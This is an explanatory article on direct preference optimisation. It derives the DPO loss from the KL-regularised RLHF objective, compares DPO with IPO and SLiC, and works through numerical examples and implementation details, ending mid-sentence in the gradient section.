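# Direct preference optimisation: the pairwise log-sigmoid loss, its implicit reward, and how IPO and SLiC differ

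## Preference pairs, reference models and the objective behind the loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Developers use it after pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to shift the model towards answers that people prefer. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss function, computed on the pairs themselves, can aim at the same objective. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) train on the same kind of data but use different losses.

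### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

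$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the language model in training. If the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41. One reason to use logarithms is that they keep the numbers manageable. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$ but a log-probability of −139.

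Each token in a response adds its log-probability, which is zero or negative, to the total, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities regardless of quality. Raw log-probabilities are therefore a poor guide to which of two responses is better.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). In the textbook recipe, the developer samples both responses from the model to be trained and asks a person to pick one. Much of the data in use was collected differently. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human judgements of Reddit-post summaries that several other models had written. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses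 from a model whose identity they did not know. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods now take their labels from a strong language model rather than a person. The symbol $\mu$ usually denotes the sampling distribution, which is the distribution that produced the responses.

A label of this kind gives the direction of a preference and leaves out its strength. To get from wins and losses to numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each response a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

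$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 0.73, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.95.

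The probability that one response to a prompt is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt therefore changes no preference probability, and no quantity of preference data is enough to infer that amount. The derivation of DPO relies on this, because a term that involves only the prompt cancels in every comparison, however hard it is to compute.

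The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people's preferences place all responses to a prompt in a single order from worst to best, because it gives each response one number. If judges on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can fit their preferences. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trace this restriction to the goal of maximising a reward, which already presupposes such an order. They suggest that where no such order exists, one may need a different notion of a best policy, such as a Nash equilibrium. Lambert considers the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well.

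### Fitting a reward model is logistic regression

Nobody observes the hidden rewards, so RLHF estimates them with a reward model $r_\phi$. This is typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Training picks the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

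$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset. A pair that the reward model gets right by a gap of 1 costs 0.31. A tie costs 0.69, and a pair that it gets wrong by 1 costs 1.31.

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of the response, $r_\phi(x,y) = \phi \cdot g(x,y)$, then the quantity inside the sigmoid is $\phi \cdot \big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)$, and the loss is that of an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability $p$ into $1-p$. A real reward model uses a neural network instead of the weighted sum but keeps the same loss.

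Tang and colleagues point out that if learning a reward is a classification problem, the logistic loss can be replaced with other losses used for classification. The squared error gives IPO, and the hinge loss (from support vector machines) gives the later form of SLiC.

Zhao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on the Reddit comparisons, though they trained it to label single summaries as good or bad instead of using the pairwise loss above. It agreed with the human choice on 71.34% of held-out pairs. Some of the shortfall will be disagreement among the raters, but the score is clearly only an approximation of what people want, and optimising hard for it will produce outputs that score well but that people don't want.

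### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF therefore does not maximise the reward alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where the KL term, like the reward, is an average over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the one from which the policy started. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from it:

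$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when both assign the same probability to every response. It grows when the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Because it is an average over samples from the policy, estimating it requires generating text from the policy and computing the probability of that text under both models.

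The coefficient $\beta$ scales the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A with reward 2 and B with reward 0, and a reference model that picks each with probability one half. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that matches the reference has an expected reward of 1 and no penalty, so its objective is 1. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log 2 = 0.69$, so its objective is 1.31. The best policy answers A 88% of the time and reaches 1.43. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for any given policy is a tenth as large, and the best policy answers A practically always.

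Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, since the reward model is accurate only on such text. It also preserves variety, because without it the policy could collapse to a few high-scoring answers. Lambert explains that with too much optimisation, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, for instance because wordy, confident prose or certain rare tokens score well. He reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

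According to Lambert, a KL penalty of this sort is still the most common safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. However, many developers of reasoning models have dropped it because they reward answers that a program can check, which makes the rewards harder to exploit, and because their long training runs benefit from freer exploration.

### The two-stage procedure and what it costs

The standard RLHF recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. OpenAI used on the order of 10,000 examples for this step in InstructGPT, which set the pattern. Developers then train on preferences in two stages. They first fit a reward model (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT), then freeze it and run reinforcement learning against it (31,000 prompts).

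Training uses reinforcement learning because a response is a string of discrete tokens, and one cannot differentiate through sampling them. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training code subtracts $\beta$ times the difference between the response's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model from each score. PPO then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers that of the others, with a clipping rule that limits how far one update can go. To estimate the expected result, PPO trains another network, called the value model or critic.

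PPO training uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Zhao and colleagues point out that the reward model and critic can each be about as large as the policy, and that developers typically keep them in memory for speed, which reduces the size of the policy they can train on given hardware. Generating new text inside the training loop also slows every step. PPO is hard to tune as well. Instead of reimplementing it for their own comparison, Zhao and colleagues measured their summaries against the published outputs of an earlier PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly released PPO model trained on the Anthropic dialogues and found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it better than an untuned base model of 2.8 billion parameters.

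*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists newer algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, that reduce this overhead by doing without the critic. They still need the reward model and sampling.

DPO needs no reward model, critic or sampling, because the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution that gives one best policy for each reward function, so a loss on rewards can be rewritten as a loss on policies. Training is then supervised learning on a fixed set of preference pairs, using only the policy and a frozen reference model. The drawback is that the policy never receives feedback on text it has just written. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO in several comparisons of preference training, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is so much simpler to run.

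### From SLiC-HF to a common framework

SLiC-HF was published on 17 May 2023, and DPO followed later the same month. SLiC-HF compared the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses directly, with no reference model in the comparison. DPO was widely adopted and SLiC-HF was not, though practitioners took some months to work out that DPO needs unusually low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first in a line of well-known models to use DPO or a variant, followed by Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B. Azar and colleagues introduced IPO in October 2023. In February 2024 Tang and colleagues put all three methods into one framework, generalised preference optimisation (GPO). Their version of SLiC includes the reference model and omits the supervised term of the original loss.

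In that framework the three methods compute the same number for each preference pair and differ in the function they apply to it. The number is built from log-ratios. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and it is positive if training has made the response more likely. The score difference $\rho$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one:

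$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and after some training the policy gives them −39 and −41. The log-ratios are +1 and −3, so their difference, $\rho$, is 4. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are therefore $e^4$, or about 55, times as high under the policy as under the reference model. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, $\rho$ is zero for every pair before the first update.

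## Deriving the log-sigmoid loss from the KL-regularised objective

The derivation starts from the KL-regularised objective, which contains an unobserved reward, and ends with the DPO loss, which contains only log-probabilities. It first finds the optimal policy for any given reward, then rearranges that formula to express the reward in terms of its optimal policy. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a human choice without an explicit reward term. Fitting that probability to the recorded choices gives the loss.

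### The best policy for a given reward

The objective is an average over prompts. If the policy can have any distribution over responses for each prompt, independently of the others, it is enough to maximise the objective for one prompt $x$ at a time:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The policy that maximises it is

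$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call the result well known, and Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for it.

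The proof rewrites the objective until only one term depends on the policy. Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

By the definition of $\pi^*$, the numerator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. The factor $Z(x)$ is the same for every response, and the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ sum to 1, so $\log Z(x)$ comes out of the sum:

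$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the reward and the reference model but not on $\pi$. Maximising $J$ therefore means minimising the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This fact, Gibbs' inequality, follows from $\log u \le u - 1$, which holds with equality only at $u = 1$. Putting $u = \pi^*/\pi$ and summing over the responses to which $\pi$ gives positive probability,

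$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi \log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi} \;\le\; \sum_y \pi\left(\frac{\pi^*}{\pi} - 1\right) = \sum_y \pi^* - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

So $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, $Z = 0.5e^2 + 0.5 = 4.19$. The best policy then chooses A with probability $3.69/4.19 = 0.88$, and the objective equals $\log 4.19 = 1.43$, the same figures as before.

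*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the same identity on the conditions that the policies and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses and that $Z(x)$ is finite. The first condition is rarely a problem because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. $Z(x)$ is finite if rewards have an upper bound. Azar and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming a finite set of responses.

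The formula depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. $\beta$ still has a definite meaning in preference training because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the reward. Under that model, a reward gap of 1 always means odds of $e$ to 1 in favour of the higher-reward response.

The best policy is hard to use in this form because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100 alone. One can estimate $Z(x)$ by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses sampled from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues consider this too much computation to be practical. Their contribution was to rearrange the formula so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy.

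### The reward as a function of its best policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is thus $\beta$ times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term still contains the intractable sum. The Bradley-Terry model, however, uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt:

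$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. With $a^*(x,y)$ as the log-ratio of a response under the best policy, the preference probability becomes

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a^*(x,y_1) - a^*(x,y_2)\big]\Big), \qquad a^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

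The $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt $x$. If the responses answered different prompts $x$ and $x'$, the difference $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')$ would remain, and computing the loss would require estimating it.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each choice is $e^{r}$ for the picked response divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the responses available at that step. Substituting the formula for the reward puts a factor of $Z(x)^\beta$ in every term of that fraction, so the factor cancels.

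### From a probability to a loss

The last equation describes the best policy for the true reward, which is unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi$ in its place and treats the right-hand side as a prediction about which response the judge chose. Maximum likelihood then selects the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the dataset gives the DPO loss:

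$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\rho)\big]$$

This is the loss used to train a reward model, with $\beta\rho$ in place of the reward gap. Neither $r$ nor $Z(x)$ appears in it.

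The DPO loss, like the reward model's, is a logistic regression loss, so DPO amounts to binary classification. The input is a prompt with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the label $\ell$ is $+1$ if $y_1$ won and $-1$ if $y_2$ won. The logit, or the log-odds the classifier gives to $y_1$ winning, is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. The loss for one example is $\log(1 + e^{-\ell \cdot \text{logit}})$. In the usual notation, the chosen response comes first, so the label is always $+1$ and the logit is $\beta\rho$. Tang and colleagues point out that a classifier of pairs could use any function of the two responses. DPO, like an ordinary reward model, uses only the difference between two numbers, one for each response.

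Suppose that a share $p$ of judges prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and that the dataset contains many of their verdicts on this pair. With logit $z$, the average loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(z) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-z)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - p$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(z) = p$. If 90% of judges prefer $y_1$, the best logit is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. A larger logit raises the loss on the 10% of verdicts that went the other way by more than it lowers it on the rest. Minimising the loss pushes the score difference up without limit only when the verdicts are unanimous.

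### A check with three responses

A table of preferences from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is a convenient test because a Bradley-Terry model fits it exactly. Responses A, B and C have rewards 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, so judges prefer B to A with probability 9/10, C to A with probability 2/3, and B to C with probability 9/11. We add a reference model that favours the worst response, A, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for A, B and C, and set $\beta = 1$.

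| Response | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.286 | −0.742 |
| B | 2.197 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.429 | 1.455 |
| C | 0.693 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.286 | −0.049 |

Dividing the weighted probabilities by their sum, $Z = 2.1$, gives the optimal policy. Each log-ratio equals the corresponding reward minus $\log Z = 0.742$, so the difference between two log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards. This difference is $1.455 + 0.742 = 2.197$ for B over A and $-0.049 + 0.742 = 0.693$ for C over A.

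DPO works in the opposite direction, from the preferences to the policy, without computing a reward or $Z$. At the minimum of the loss, the logit for B over A is $\log 9$, so the odds of B against A must be nine times as high under the policy as under the reference model, or $9 \times 0.1/0.6 = 1.5$. The odds of C against A must double, from 0.5 to 1. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 1. Since they add up to 1, they are 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286, which is the optimal policy from the table.

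Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 moves the optimal policy further from the reference policy, to 0.061, 0.818 and 0.121. The differences between log-ratios double, so multiplying them by the new $\beta$ gives the same reward differences as before.

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives A and C equal probability, although judges prefer C to A two to one. The reference model made A twice as likely as C, and the preference for C exactly offsets this. Inferring preferences from a trained policy therefore requires comparing it with the reference model.

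### When DPO and the two-stage procedure agree

Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss by assuming that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues showed in their Proposition 4 that DPO's agreement with RLHF does not depend on this assumption. If some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss for a given set of preferences, the policy that is optimal for the DPO loss is also the one that maximises the KL-regularised objective with that reward.

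The proof matches reward functions with policies. Each reward function $r$ has a best policy $\pi_r$, and the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt equals $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios $\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The Bradley-Terry loss of $r$ therefore equals the DPO loss of $\pi_r$. Conversely, every policy $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward function, such as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If $r$ minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, then $\pi_r$ must minimise the DPO loss, because any policy with a lower DPO loss would correspond to a reward function with a lower Bradley-Terry loss than $r$. By the same reasoning, if a policy minimises the DPO loss, its corresponding reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

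The proof does not depend on how judges make their choices or on the log-sigmoid in particular. Tang and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for their whole family of losses, including those of IPO and reference-normalised SLiC, provided that RLHF fits its reward model with the same outer loss.

The argument assumes that the loss has a minimiser. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, a larger reward gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. This case motivated IPO.

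The optimum is unique only if the preference data also cover the responses that the reference model can produce. Suppose the dataset for the three-response example compares only A with B. The loss then fixes the odds of B against A at 1.5, but the policies (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.04, 0.06, 0.9) have the same loss, even though the second answers C 90% of the time. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for the IPO loss, which depends on the same ratios. Proposition 4 still applies, since the reward of C is equally undetermined, but it then matches one set of solutions to another and does not determine which of them training will find.

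The policy must also be able to represent the optimum. The proof treats the policy as a table in which every response to every prompt has its own adjustable probability. A language model has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, given enough data, DPO still finds the RLHF policy if the model can express the true reward through its log-ratios. Otherwise, the result depends on how often each pair was compared, even when the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

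*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the proof of Proposition 4 to a restricted set of policies. The correspondence still holds if the reward model can express only the implicit rewards of permitted policies. An ordinary reward model is a separate network without this limit, so in practice the two procedures can give different results.

All of these results concern global minima. Tang and colleagues caution that such arguments may not always hold in practice. Near the reference model, the DPO and IPO losses in effect penalise the squared score difference on the recorded pairs. Tang and colleagues give a toy example in which reducing that square locally need not reduce the KL divergence.

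### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs something more. They claim that it holds only if the RLHF-optimal policy itself gives every preferred response a higher probability than its rival, which requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

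We can test this with the three-response example. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is stronger, and the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.453, 0.227 and 0.320. It favours A over C although judges prefer C, so the condition fails. Yet $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios of C and A is $2 \times (0.066 + 0.281) = 0.69$, and $\sigma(0.69)$ is two thirds, which equals the share of judges who prefer C. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the RLHF optimum still minimises the DPO loss.

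Their proof is wrong because it counts only the comparisons that the preferred response won. It starts from the RLHF optimum, shifts some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and shows that the DPO loss falls on those comparisons. In the example, A wins a third of its comparisons with C, and the shift raises the loss on those by more than it lowers the loss on the others. The argument also never uses the failed condition, so it would equally rule out the equivalence in the cases where Yang and colleagues say it holds. It is correct when every label for a pair favours the same response, but then the loss has no minimiser and Proposition 4 does not apply.

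Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution into the Bradley-Terry model is valid whichever response is more probable under the optimal policy. They are right that a policy can lower its DPO loss while still giving the rejected response the higher probability. In the example at $\beta = 2$, even the policy with the lowest possible loss gives A a higher probability than C. The KL penalty causes this, and because that policy is also the RLHF optimum, RLHF has the same property.

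### What remains of the Bradley-Terry assumption

Proposition 4 establishes that two procedures produce the same policy. Whether that policy reflects what people prefer still depends partly on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

If the assumption is true, the rewards fitted by maximum likelihood converge to the true Bradley-Terry parameters as data accumulate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites statistical results showing this, going back to 2004. How often the developer sampled each pair does not matter in the limit, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses, because one set of rewards fits every pair exactly. Azar and colleagues also describe the optimum in terms of preferences alone. Under Bradley-Terry, a response's reward equals its average log-odds of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$, plus a constant.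 DPO and RLHF therefore both maximise those average log-odds, less the KL penalty.

If the assumption is false, no set of rewards fits every pair, and the minimiser is a compromise. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward of one response $y$ to zero shows what kind of compromise it is:

$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, p(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

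The right-hand side is the rate at which $y$ wins against responses drawn from $\mu$. The left-hand side rises with the reward of $y$, so the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that this ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule, when every pair has equal weight.

The order can then depend on which responses are in the dataset. Suppose that 90% of judges prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If $\mu$ produces the three equally often, their average win rates are 0.57, 0.50 and 0.43, and the fitted reward ranks A first and C last. If the judges' preferences stay the same but $\mu$ produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the win rates become 0.38, 0.78 and 0.48, and the fitted reward ranks B first and A last.

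*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for weak preferences. The fitted rewards are then a weighted least-squares approximation to the judges' log-odds, with weights set by how often each pair was sampled. In one of its three-item examples, the fit ranks an item above the one judges would choose after full deliberation.

A developer who uses DPO on a public dataset usually cannot control $\mu$, because other models wrote the responses. If preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, the trained policy will favour the responses that did well against those models' output. Fitting an explicit reward model to the same comparisons would lead to the same problem.

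## Computing the DPO loss and following one update

For each preference pair, a DPO training step uses four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The step calculates the score difference $\rho$ and the loss from these values, and the optimiser then updates only the policy.

```
π_ref = frozen copy of the starting model
π     = trainable copy of the starting model

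function logp(model, x, y):
    run the model on prompt x followed by response y
    return the sum of log-probabilities over the tokens of y only

for each batch of pairs (x, y_w, y_l):
    ρ    = [logp(π, x, y_w) − logp(π_ref, x, y_w)]
         − [logp(π, x, y_l) − logp(π_ref, x, y_l)]
    loss = batch average of −log σ(β·ρ)
    take one optimiser step on the parameters of π
```

### Choosing the reference model

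In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the supervised fine-tuned model that wrote the responses is both the reference and the starting policy. Developers who reuse a public dataset often cannot get that model, so they first fine-tune another model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data. Rafailov and colleagues did this for the Anthropic dialogues, starting from Pythia-2.8B, an open base model.

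Whether the extra fine-tuning helps seems to depend on how good the chosen responses are. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. When they ran DPO on a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, 55.4% of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%.

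*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes the opposite case. Ai2 built 200,000 pairs by taking the chosen response from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a weak model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered a 7B model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ai2 conjectures that the model had already trained on better examples, so it had nothing left to gain from imitating these but could still learn from the contrast between the strong and weak responses.

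### From text to log-probabilities

The code reads each response token's log-probability from the model's output at the previous position. It sums the log-probabilities, using a mask to exclude prompt and padding tokens.

Including the prompt tokens would not change $\rho$ in the standard loss. The prompt comes first in both sequences, so its tokens have the same log-probabilities in each and cancel when the code subtracts the rejected response's total from the chosen one's. Masking the prompt matters for each response's separate log-ratio and for variants of the loss that divide by length.

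Truncation can do more damage, because little of either response may remain after a long prompt. The documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the TRL library, gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and response together, and the trainer cuts off anything beyond it. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a run with a stricter rule, which kept only pairs in which both sequences were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

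The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities for a given pair are fixed. The developer can compute them once before training, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference model from memory. Hugging Face offers this as an option, but it can't be combined with the option that moves the reference model towards the policy every few hundred steps. If the developer trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, the original network with the adapter switched off can serve as the reference.

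### A worked example

Suppose the four log-probabilities for a pair, partway through training, are as follows.

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | +3 |
| Rejected | −50 | −48 | −2 |

The score difference is $\rho = 3 - (-2) = 5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the logit is 0.5, and the implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$.

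Rafailov and colleagues' published code subtracts in a different order. It takes the log-probability gap between the two responses under the policy, $-42 - (-50) = 8$, and subtracts the gap under the reference model, $-45 - (-48) = 3$, which again gives 5. This order shows that the reference model already favoured the chosen response by 3 and that training has widened the gap by 5.

Before the first update, when $\rho = 0$ for every pair, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for any $\beta$. If the first logged loss differs noticeably from 0.693, the policy and the reference model are not computing the same probabilities. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can cause this mismatch, and Hugging Face's trainer disables it in both models by default.

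Because $\beta$ is only 0.1, the loss is still 0.474 after the policy has multiplied the odds of the chosen response by $e^5$, or about 148. For an implied preference of 90%, $\beta\rho$ must reach $\log 9 = 2.2$, so $\rho$ must reach 22 and the odds must change by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. In a pair of 200-token responses, this requires an average shift of only about 0.055 in the log-probability of each token, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one.

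### The gradient

Write $z = \beta\rho$ for the logit. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-(1 - \sigma(z))$, which equals $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out when we differentiate $\rho$ with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

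By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

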